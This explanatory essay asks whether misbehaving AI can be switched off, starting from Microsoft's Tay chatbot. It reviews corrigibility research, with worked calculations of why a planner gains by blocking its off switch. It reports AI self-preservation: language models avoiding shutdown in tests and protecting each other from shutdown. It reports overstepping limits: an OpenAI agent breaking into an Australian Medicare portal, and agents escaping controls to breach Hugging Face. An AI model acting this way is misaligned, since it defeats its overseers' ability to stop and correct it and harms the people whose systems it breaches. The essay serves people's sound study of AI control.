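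O'Brien and colleagues want developers to prepare for emergencies in which shutting down a model would be costly, and Perez wants laws that settle who may stop a system and on what evidence. Neither work uses Tay to argue that AI is safe. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a Second Thoughts blog post published shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive in November 2023, uses Tay to argue that shutdowns are hard to get right. It points out that Microsoft accidentally turned Tay back on a week after taking it offline.

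Writers cite Tay much more often as an example of poor testing or data poisoning than as an example of a working off switch. Miller and colleagues use it to criticise Microsoft's preparation, and MITRE's catalogue lists it as poisoning. Rivas and colleagues call it a "textbook case" of a failed attempt to build a chatbot that learns and adapts. Tallam cites it and the algorithm that graded British school-leavers as two systems that lacked proper oversight.

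People often argue that an AI can simply be switched off without citing Tay. Conscious Entities' *The kill switch* (2016) recalls a colleague who used to say that computers would never be dangerous, because you could pull the plug out if they got cheeky. In *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer who had met policymakers says this was one of their key questions.

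Powerful people in the industry make a related demand. Fortune (2024) reported that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wanted someone ready and able to shut AI systems down once they start improving themselves. Satya Nadella said in October 2026 that authorised people must be able to pause or stop an AI system at any time, including in the middle of a task. According to the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *MS CEO "AI 언제든 멈출 수 있어야"⋯비상 장치 강조*, Nadella also wanted companies to keep the controls outside the model, where it could not change them. The article does not mention Tay, although Nadella was running Microsoft when the company shut Tay down. The switch-off objection assumes that people already have the ability Schmidt and Nadella were asking for, which companies must take care to build and maintain.

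### The argument in premises

Since nobody seems to have published the full argument from Tay, it has to be put together from its parts. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. The fault was visible, because anyone on Twitter could read Tay's abusive replies.
2. Microsoft had the power to stop Tay, which ran on the company's own computers.
3. Microsoft had a good reason to stop it, because the tweets were damaging the company's reputation and nobody depended on the chatbot.
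4. Tay did nothing to prevent the shutdown.
5. The harm stopped, because Tay posted no more abuse once it was offline.
6. Other AI systems also need machines, electricity and staff, and people control all of these.

Therefore, people can switch off other AI systems that misbehave before they do great damage.

The argument's facts about Tay are mostly sound. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a guide to assessing the risks of AI systems, uses Tay as a case study and supports several of its premises. It says that Tay was only a demonstration, so deactivating it had no practical downside. It also rates Tay's potential to escape at the lowest of four levels, since Tay could only produce text. For comparison, the guide examines HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which controls a spaceship and kills members of its crew to avoid being disconnected.

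The same guide gives Tay only 2 out of 5 for how easily its operators could correct a failure, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner gets 5. Tay's score is strange because, by the guide's own definition, correction is easy if people can turn the system off without disrupting anything, and that was true of Tay. The low score would make more sense as a judgment on how hard it was to repair the chatbot, which Microsoft never publicly managed to do. Microsoft could stop Tay from insulting anyone else without understanding why it had insulted Zoë Quinn. Switching a system off is often much easier than fixing it, which supports the switch-off objection.

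The decision was also easier to defend because the fault was visible. A reader of the Second Thoughts post argued that OpenAI's board failed to remove its chief executive because it never gave the public a convincing reason. The reader thought switching off an AI would work if the people doing it had a real reason. Microsoft had one, since it could point to tweets calling for genocide. Some users campaigned for Tay's return under the hashtag #FreeTay, but hardly anyone else thought the company should have left the chatbot running.

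Microsoft did not stop Tay quickly, however, even though the fault was visible. Its employees were deleting Tay's tweets an hour and a half before they took it offline. Perez's simplest example of a stop is the red button beside an escalator. The danger is plain, using the button takes no expertise or permission, and stopping is usually safe. Tay was almost as simple, except that only Microsoft could switch it off. But people don't always use even an escalator button. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it. He later died. The argument depends on somebody acting in time, which a visible fault and a working switch do not guarantee.

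The shutdown did not remove the copies people had already made of Tay's tweets. For an entertainment chatbot, this hardly weakens the argument, because screenshots could not produce new abuse by themselves. If a system had already moved money or damaged equipment, more harm would remain after somebody switched it off.

Tay was only one chatbot, and applying the conclusion to other systems depends on the claim that people control what those systems need to run. The best support for that claim comes from outside the Tay case. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which lists measures that governments might need in an emergency, describes shutdown as relatively straightforward technically as long as the AI is confined to data centres. These are large buildings with owners, employees and power supplies, so the authorities can find them.

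Perez's study offers broader support than the single case of Tay, because it classified none of its 1,213 incidents as impossible to stop even in principle. This suggests that physics or computer science seldom prevents people from stopping an AI system. But nothing stopped the system in 972 of the incidents. In 340 of these, somebody could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, stopping it was possible only in principle, because people would first have had to create a legal power or develop a technology that did not exist. This split is rough, because the two AI models Perez used to classify the incidents agreed on this question only about 60 percent of the time, before Perez settled the differences.

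A common reply to the argument is that society may come to depend on a system too much to turn it off. Conscious Entities gives the example of a computer that runs air traffic control, since nobody could land all the planes with pencil and paper. But it also suggests that engineers can keep simpler backup systems and let people take over essential tools by hand. With such preparations, people could switch off much more than an entertainment chatbot. The argument then becomes the more modest claim that people can switch off a misbehaving AI if they have kept control of its machines, are watching it closely and have arranged to manage without it. Tay met these conditions without much planning, apart from the close watching.

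### Why Tay is easy to cite

Few people had seen a chatbot cause an international scandal before Tay, and the news about red buttons followed within three months. Tay has also stayed famous. Years later, when the chatbots in the news were Grok and ChatGPT, the headline of Laptop Mag's *Think Grok is bad?* called Tay an AI "so evil it had to be erased (twice)". Microsoft had not erased Tay the first time, but the headline shows how easily the story becomes one about a dangerous machine and the people who destroyed it.

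The story is also short and has a clear end. A writer can tell it in a sentence without explaining any technology.

Systems that nobody stops rarely make stories as good as Tay's. American courts used COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, for years after critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial bias. People challenged it in court, but according to Perez, neither the judges nor anyone else stopped it. That story has no clear ending, so it is much less likely to come to mind when someone asks whether people can switch off a harmful AI. Anyone who judges by the most memorable cases will probably overestimate how often people switch off harmful AI.

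## The case that Tay had no reason to resist

The argument from Tay relies partly on the fact that the chatbot did nothing to prevent its own shutdown. Critics reply that Tay was never going to resist, because it chose replies to messages and had no aim that a shutdown would defeat. Stopping it was therefore a poor test of whether people can stop a system that does have such an aim.

The critics' position is older than Tay. In January 2015 Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, wrote that people who found a bug in an AI system of that time could simply stop it and change it as they liked. They expected trouble only from far more capable systems, which might be able to interfere with attempts to "pull the plug". People who worried about AI resisting shutdown and people who did not would therefore have predicted the same thing about Tay. An observation that both sides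 expect should hardly change anyone's mind, as the usual rule for updating odds shows:

```
new odds that later systems will resist =
    old odds × (chance that Tay stops, if later systems will resist)
             / (chance that Tay stops, if they won't)
```

Both chances were close to 1, so the odds stay about where they were.

### Why an aim can be a reason to stay on

Steve Omohundro set out the general argument in a widely read paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, and summarised it in a ten-minute talk in March 2008. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, used "intelligent system" to mean one that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal. His example was a chess-playing robot. It can't play chess once someone turns it off, so letting that happen is a very bad move by its own standards. He argued that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would try to stop anyone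 who wanted to unplug it.

Two months before Tay's launch, Omohundro complained that very smart people still disputed this in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). Some told him he was treating machines like humans, and others said the argument applied only to creatures that had evolved or had emotions. But his argument does not mention fear, and he thought it applied equally to companies and bacteria. These would be good objections to a different claim, that a chess robot fears death.

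The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more careful version of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One of these is staying in operation. An agent that places no value on its own survival still has a reason to survive if its goal extends some way into the future and it can do more for that goal by continuing to operate. Bostrom avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have no such urge to file tax returns, for example, but they file them because not filing would get in the way of other things they want.

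Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016), Russell dismissed the suggestion that we can switch such machines off, "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility". This is a fair answer to anyone who expects a very capable planner to overlook its off switch, but it doesn't apply to Tay, because Tay never planned anything.

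### The calculation for a planner and for Tay

A small example shows how the incentive arises. Suppose a planner gets 10 points for finishing its task and none for anything else. There is a 30% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. It can block the switch with certainty, but it loses 1 point if it does.

```
leave the switch alone:  0.7 × 10 = 7
block the switch:        10 − 1   = 9
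```

The planner does better by blocking the switch, even though survival is not among its values. Blocking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a shutdown multiplied by the value of the task exceeds the value lost by blocking. Here that product is 0.3 × 10, or 3. If blocking lost the planner more than 3, or if the chance of a shutdown were below 0.1, the planner would not block the switch. People can therefore weaken the incentive by making the switch harder to block, without changing the planner's aim.

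Tay probably made no calculation of this kind. If it worked like XiaoIce, it posted a reply that scored well for the current message, and the score didn't account for what would happen later or whether Tay would still be running. With a future value of 0, leaving the switch alone is worth 0 and blocking it is worth −1. Tay also had no way to block the switch, because it could only post text and captions.

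Microsoft never published Tay's design, so this is an inference, but it is a safe one because none of the methods outsiders have suggested Tay used requires a program to plan for its own future.

A chatbot built to keep people talking for as long as possible would be a harder case, because its choice of reply would depend on what happens later. It might pass over the best reply now for one that leads to a longer conversation. To resist shutdown, though, it would still need to represent the fact that people can switch it off, and have some way to affect whether they do. Soares and colleagues thought the problem arises only when a system is capable enough to consider options such as disabling its shutdown code or manipulating its programmers.

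Four years before Tay's shutdown, Bostrom warned that people tend to see minds in very simple programs, and gave the 1966 chatbot Eliza as his example. Tay's tweets could easily give the impression that it had a reason to resist. It signed off by saying it needed sleep, and some users then campaigned to free it. Its return on 30 March was accidental, so it didn't show any persistence on Tay's part.

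### Corrigibility and the price of a shutdown

In three papers from 2015 and 2016, researchers tried to remove an AI system's incentive to block its off switch. Soares and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, called a system "corrigible" if it accepts correction from its makers. Such a system at least tolerates their attempts to change it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and makes sure any new systems it builds are corrigible too.

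They did not think designers could prevent resistance by adding penalties for bad behaviour, because a planner with a reason to resist would look for a form of resistance the penalties didn't cover. They compared adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

Designers could instead reward the planner for being shut down, but the reward has to be the right size. In the example above, suppose the planner receives 4 if someone switches it off. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4, or 8.2, and blocking it is still worth 9, so the planner would block it. If the reward is 15, leaving the switch alone is worth 11.5, but pressing it is worth 14 after a penalty of 1, so the planner would switch itself off instead of doing its job. A planner that could not reach the switch might do harm to get people to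 press it. Soares and colleagues proved that, in general, rewards that are too low or too high create these incentives. A reward of 10 works here because a shutdown is then worth as much as finishing the task.

The right amount of compensation changes as the planner's prospects change, so a method called utility indifference, based on work by Stuart Armstrong, keeps adjusting it. The planner always receives enough to make shutting down worth as much as it expected from carrying on, and it does shut down when someone presses the button. It will not sacrifice anything to make a button press more or less likely.

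The method fails in other ways. If the planner wrote software to run heavy machinery on a building site, the planner would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey the shutdown button, because the compensation makes up for any loss.

The planner can also have a reason to press the button itself. For example, if it gets 10 when a coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But the method makes the planner judge each action only by the outcomes in which nobody presses the button. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the only such outcome is heads, so it values building the arm at 10. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet solved even this simplified version of the problem.

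### Learning to ignore interruptions

In June 2016, reporters connected Tay with the "red button" paper, Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*. The paper dealt with a narrower problem in reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Orseau and Armstrong wanted to keep such a machine from learning to avoid the people who interrupt it.

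Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. The average reward for carrying falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody wanted to teach it.

Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate how good an action is from the reward it brings and the value of what comes next, but they fill in the last part differently:

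```
Q-learning:  reward + discounted value of the best next action
Sarsa:       reward + discounted value of the next action actually taken
```

When a person forces the robot to stop, Sarsa counts stopping as the robot's next action and so learns that going outside is less valuable. Q-learning ignores the forced stop and uses the best action the robot could have taken. Orseau and Armstrong proved that under standard conditions Q-learning eventually behaves as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. A small change gives Sarsa the same property. During an interruption, the modified version uses the action the robot would have chosen for itself.

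For the planner in the example, this amounts to setting the chance of a shutdown to 0, so leaving the switch alone is worth 10 and blocking it is worth 9. Orseau and Armstrong proved a similar result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in a huge range of environments, though no real computer could run it. They offered the result as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent system would resist shutdown. It shows that resistance is not inevitable, but it is consistent with Omohundro's claim that machines would resist unless people designed them very carefully, because this agent was designed that way.

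MIRI's *New paper* (2016) welcomed the result as a new approach to corrigibility, but the result depends on demanding conditions. Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designers had given the machine the right rewards. Their proofs also require that the button sometimes has no effect early on, so that the machine can explore enough to learn its task. They did not know whether every learning method could be adapted in this way.

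### A machine that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tries to give a machine a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot considering an action can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is not certain what that is.

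Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −10. A human who knows the action's value will allow it only if it is worth 10.

```
act at once:  0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
switch off:   0
wait:         0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0  = 6
```

The robot gains 4 by waiting because the human's decision gives it new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever, given the robot's information, the action could turn out either good or bad.

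Real people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly one time in ten, waiting is still worth 5 to this robot. But a robot that is certain the action is worth 10 gets 10 by acting at once and only 9 by waiting, so it has a reason to bypass the human. Sometimes bypassing the human would be right. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not let the toddler switch it off.

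*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what people want. But a robot with no idea what people want is useless, so designers cannot make it as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this a fine balance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

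Soares and colleagues had raised a more serious objection the year before, that a robot can be uncertain about the details and still have the wrong aim. If its makers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, it may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the robot's aim is the human's good. It also assumes that the robot can learn about that good only from the human's use of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, look for the answer on its own and then decide.

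### Language models since 2025

Since 2025, researchers have found that some leading language models, including the most capable ones in a large study, avoid shutdown in certain artificial tests (Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). Google DeepMind's interpretability team replied in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* that unclear instructions explained the behaviour in one such test, since the models stopped avoiding shutdown when the instructions put it ahead of the task.

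Some readers of the DeepMind post objected that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task follows the same logic as the chess robot, even if a clearer instruction can override it. The team answered that an aim people supply and can override is much less dangerous than one the model carries from task to task. Unclear or overemphatic instructions may not fully explain why models resist shutdown. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), another team found models protecting each other from shutdown even though its prompts did not stress the importance of finishing a task.

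Whatever the explanation, these models had something Tay lacked, a task that a shutdown would interrupt.

### Whether AI systems need such aims

The worked example shows that a machine can resist shutdown without being programmed to preserve itself, contrary to what some people hold. But the planner in the example has a single aim and is indifferent to everything else, including what the people who can switch it off want, and designers don't have to build systems that way.

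Thorstad develops this objection by pointing out that a system may have many aims, some of which, such as respect for people's wishes, may count against resisting. A request to stop can also change what the system expects to happen if it continues. Suppose the request persuades the system that finishing its task is as likely to do harm worth −20 as good worth 10. Finishing is then worth −5 on average, so the system should prefer to stop. Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain why a capable system would misunderstand or disregard an urgent warning. That is a reasonable demand, but Soares and colleagues had already partly answered it by arguing that the more complex a system's aims are, the less likely programmers are to specify them perfectly at the first attempt.

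Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar offered another answer in 2023. They assumed that a system is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training, and showed that in some unfamiliar situations most of those sets favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because training also affects what a system does in unfamiliar situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

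Designers could also choose aims that make resistance pointless. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving a system the aim of being shut down. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off and harm nobody. Omohundro had already acknowledged that his argument does not apply to such a goal, but he considered this exception irrelevant to most real systems. Soares and colleagues described the obvious danger, that the system might manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button. The proposal's defenders think this problem is less serious than it looks.

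Carissa Cullen and colleagues instead trained simple agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. Thorstad reports that the agents, which collected coins in small grid worlds, learned to do nearly as well as possible in however long they had, without trying to get more time. Thorstad objects that an agent with no preference about how long it runs will often pass up a chance to do much more good by running longer.

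If designers can choose such aims, a record of successful shutdowns is stronger evidence than the critics allow. Tay's shutdown counts against anyone who expected trouble from a chatbot of its kind. Omohundro's prediction covered "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", but he did not say how powerful a system had to be, so no shutdown of a weaker system could prove him wrong. People who make the switch-off objection can fairly ask the critics which systems they expect to resist, and count each one that stops without trouble as evidence against the critics' view.

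How much each shutdown counts as evidence depends on what the system could have done. A hundred more shutdowns like Tay's would mostly confirm that people can stop chatbots like Tay. A few shutdowns of capable planners that had unfinished tasks and a way to prevent the shutdown would be much better evidence. Thorstad thinks the recent tests already provide some evidence of this kind, because most of the models in the largest study he discusses gave little sign of resisting.

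## Whether today's systems can be stopped as Tay was

Even a system with no reason to resist shutdown can be hard to stop if its operator lacks the means or the will. Tay was easy to stop because it met six practical conditions. The leading AI systems of 2026 meet some of these conditions, but rarely all.

| Condition | Tay in March 2016 | AI systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | Microsoft built and ran it | Often the developer and several partners |
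| One hosted service | Yes | Usually hosted, but often on several services |
| No copies outside | None | None of Claude or GPT, any number of open-weight models |
| No dependent customers | It was for entertainment | Businesses and armed forces use them for work |
| Little revenue at stake | Free to use | Tens of billions of dollars a year for the largest companies |
| A fault anyone could see | Public tweets | Sometimes public, often hidden in private use or internal tests |

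A company may be unable to stop a system if copies exist outside its control. If the system has customers and brings in revenue, the company can usually still stop it but is less willing to. If the fault is hidden, the company may not know there is a reason to stop the system.

### Operators and copies

Many of the best-known models are still hosted services, as Tay was. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, that Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT are available only through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. Customers receive the model's answers but not the model itself, so the developer can cut off their access. Developers routinely retire old models this way. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has discontinued every version of its chatbot Grok released before 2026.

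However, a hosted model can be available through more than one service. When Grok 4.6 came out in August 2026, customers could use it through the company's API, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from many developers. Withdrawing it completely from all of these would take more work than stopping Tay, but contracts and access controls should make it manageable.

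A developer gives up the power to shut a model down when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download the model and run it without the developer's help. xAI released the first version of Grok under a free licence and has since discontinued it, but people who kept a copy can still use it.

Open-weight models are not far behind the best hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a score on a combined index of tests and the public release of an open-weight model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 4 November 2026, was 64 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind. Earlier releases fell within the same range, with Llama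 3.1 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in 2025.

If a developer withdraws a hosted model because it can do something dangerous, by these figures people may still be able to download a model of similar general ability within about six months of the hosted one's release, and nobody can withdraw that copy. A particular ability may spread faster or slower than the overall score suggests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates.

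Few people can run the largest open models at home. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would need about 1.1 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what an ordinary laptop has. Many customers therefore pay a hosting company to run open models for them. One host, Fireworks, was processing 40 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day by August 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. If a few large hosts agreed to drop a dangerous model, they could probably end much of its ordinary use within hours. But the users it would be most important to stop, such as a criminal group or a government with its own computers, could keep running it.

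Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open models that summer and decided against it. A ban could have stopped American companies from publishing new weights, but it could not have recalled the copies people already had.

### Customers and revenue

Withdrawing Tay embarrassed Microsoft but did it little other harm. OpenAI, by contrast, said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion or more in August, or about $178 million a day. A one-day shutdown would cost Anthropic less than that, because many customers would still pay their bills. A shutdown of several weeks could cost far more if customers moved permanently to a competitor.

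Some customers also do work that they cannot easily interrupt. The Pentagon's AI chief has described Grok as one of four AI systems that "support mission-critical operations" on classified American military networks. O'Brien and colleagues had worried about this kind of dependence in 2023. An operator now has to consider what other work an emergency stop would interrupt.

Competition reduces this problem. If the military has four systems for similar work, it may be able to manage without one of them, and a business can prepare its software to switch between companies' models. This works only if the customer has arranged it beforehand and the other models don't have the same fault.

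Revenue and dependence do not always prevent a company from acting, but they make it more likely to look for a smaller step than full withdrawal, as xAI did in 2025 with a chatbot that behaved much like Tay.

### Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

Grok replies publicly to strangers on X, which was called Twitter in Tay's time. On Friday 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved it "significantly". Over the weekend the company changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each user's message. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI added a line instructing Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.

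A further update followed at about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July. xAI later said it had accidentally brought back some old instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which was risky on a site where some posts came from neo-Nazis.

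In 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. A troll using the name Cindy Steinberg had insulted children who died in a Texas flood, and Grok treated the surname as evidence of a pattern among Jews. When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, Grok chose Hitler. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that when someone asked why, Grok recommended rounding people up and putting them in camps. Grok also linked the Steinberg account to a woman in a screenshot who apparently had nothing to do with it.

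Hostile users joined in, as they had with Tay. NPR found that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust and that other users got it to write violent stories about rape. Grok composed its own arguments for persecuting Jews and defended them when people objected, so users did not need a command that made it repeat their words. Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

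xAI said the faulty update was live for 16 hours, which would put its end at about 3 pm Pacific, or 6 pm Eastern, on 8 July. The other reports fit this. At around 6 pm Eastern, Czopek writes, Grok's account was calling its earlier posts "an unacceptable error", and about an hour later it announced that xAI was removing them. By coincidence, Tay's first release also lasted 16 hours.

xAI was probably slower to pause Grok than it needed to be. It said it had noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and started investigating immediately. If it meant the morning in California, at least three hours passed before Grok stopped answering. xAI found the responsible instructions by removing lines and testing the results, but did not say whether it did this before or after the pause. It could have paused the public replies first and looked for the cause afterwards. Microsoft had also responded before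 stopping its chatbot, deleting tweets while Tay kept posting.

xAI then restricted Grok much less than Microsoft had restricted Tay. It deleted posts and stopped the text replies on X, and for a while Grok answered there only with images, until those stopped too. People could still talk to it in private, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. This was defensible if the old instructions affected only Grok's account on X, as xAI's explanation implies. It would have been much harder to defend if the private version had been giving the same answers where nobody else could see them.

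Despite the pause, xAI launched Grok 4 as planned on 9 July, the day after the posts, along with a $300-a-month subscription. It apologised late on 11 July, by which time it had deleted the old instructions and reworked the system. Grok was soon replying in public again, and some of its first replies were to trolls who wanted "MechaHitler" back. Tesla began adding Grok to its cars on 12 July. Later that month, xAI announced a version for government customers as part of a $200 million contract with the Defense Department.

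xAI did not explain why it kept the product in service, but two reasons are fairly clear. The company believed that a few lines of text had caused the problem, and it could delete them without retraining the model. Microsoft never announced a comparable repair for Tay. xAI also had subscriptions to sell, a new model about to launch and a social network that used Grok as one of its features, while Microsoft could abandon an experiment without disturbing the rest of its business.

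The incident did not much change xAI's plans for Grok's personality. On 15 July, one week after Grok had praised Hitler, xAI put the instruction about politically incorrect claims back into the system prompt. This was a bold decision, though it did not necessarily undo the repair, because xAI said other lines had caused the Nazi posts.

xAI again chose a partial restriction in January 2026, when people used Grok to make undressed images of women and children. On X, the company limited image generation to paying subscribers, while the separate Grok app still let people make pictures without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days, and Turkey had blocked part of it in July 2025. Governments can therefore stop a service inside their borders when its operator won't, though the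 system keeps running everywhere else.

Partial restrictions stop the most harmful use while sparing customers who had nothing to do with it, and a company may act sooner when doing so does less damage to its business. But an operator can choose the restriction that hurts its business least and leave much of the harm in place. In the case of the undressed images, a subscription requirement that did not apply to the app was a weak response.

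### A fault that nobody outside could see

Tay and Grok misbehaved in front of large audiences. Zoë Quinn could complain about Tay's insult on the evening it appeared, and X users noticed Grok's posts within hours. An incident in Australia in June 2026 shows what can happen without such an audience.

The incident involved an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by itself using websites and other software. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament. Early on Friday 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from a government health institute and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance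 scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company took another 29 days to tell the Australian agency responsible for Medicare. Its email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

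OpenAI ran the agent on computers it owned or rented and could have stopped it, but nobody with the power to do so seems to have known what the agent was doing. By August the run was presumably long over, and switching it off then could not have prevented the breach. OpenAI also could not have prevented the breach by withdrawing the agent from the public, because it had never been a public product.

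OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, deleted data or kept a way back in. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and warned that an incident in another area could be more serious. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response.

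Australia now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. Such a rule could shorten the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but it would do little about the 54 days before the discovery, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. A government review also suggested making it a criminal offence for developers to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. That would give developers more reason to monitor their systems closely, including those the public never uses.

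### Emergency shutdown in 2026

Developers have begun to prepare for emergencies that require stopping a system quickly. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported that OpenAI had overhauled its procedures after some of its agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When staff receive a warning about an agent, they now have to pause its activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the warning was a false alarm.

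Under OpenAI's rule, an agent stops unless somebody finds a good reason to let it continue, so it stops if people hesitate. Tay, by contrast, kept running until somebody at Microsoft decided to stop it. The rule would have suited Tay well, but it depends on someone receiving a warning.

OpenAI also described "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as a goal, not as something it had already built. These would not have to wait for a person. Noel Sharkey wished for something similar in Tay's case in 2016. An automatic stop is faster, but it will sometimes interrupt useful work by mistake, and those mistakes do more harm as more customers depend on the system.

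Salesforce's MuleSoft offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets a customer halt a single request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, every agent on the company's account. People could be more willing to use the switch if they don't have to shut down a whole business to deal with one bad agent. MuleSoft says a stop order holds even if an agent tries to evade it. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, so MuleSoft's claim is most convincing for agents that have no reason to evade a stop order.

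Axios also warns that "There's no single plug to pull", because a company can turn off individual servers but powerful AI systems run across many computers. This is true of the hardware, and it would matter a great deal if a system could move between machines or if its operator had lost track of where it was running. It matters much less for an ordinary hosted service, because the operator can stop answering customers without finding every server, just as Microsoft did not need to cut the power to silence Tay.

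The most capable public models were still services of this kind in 2026. In Mozilla's ranking for 1 September, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. If one of those top four started abusing its users, its developer could withdraw it, probably within minutes of deciding to. People who make the switch-off objection are right about that much. Customers would complain, but unlike users of an open-weight model, they would have no copy to run.

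Stopping the copies would require control over something else they need, such as computing power. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation. Authorities could then cut off a model's computing power even if its developer had published the weights. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says engineers would have to make them much harder to circumvent. The countries with access to such chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all the most advanced ones. A new requirement would not by itself add it to chips people already own.
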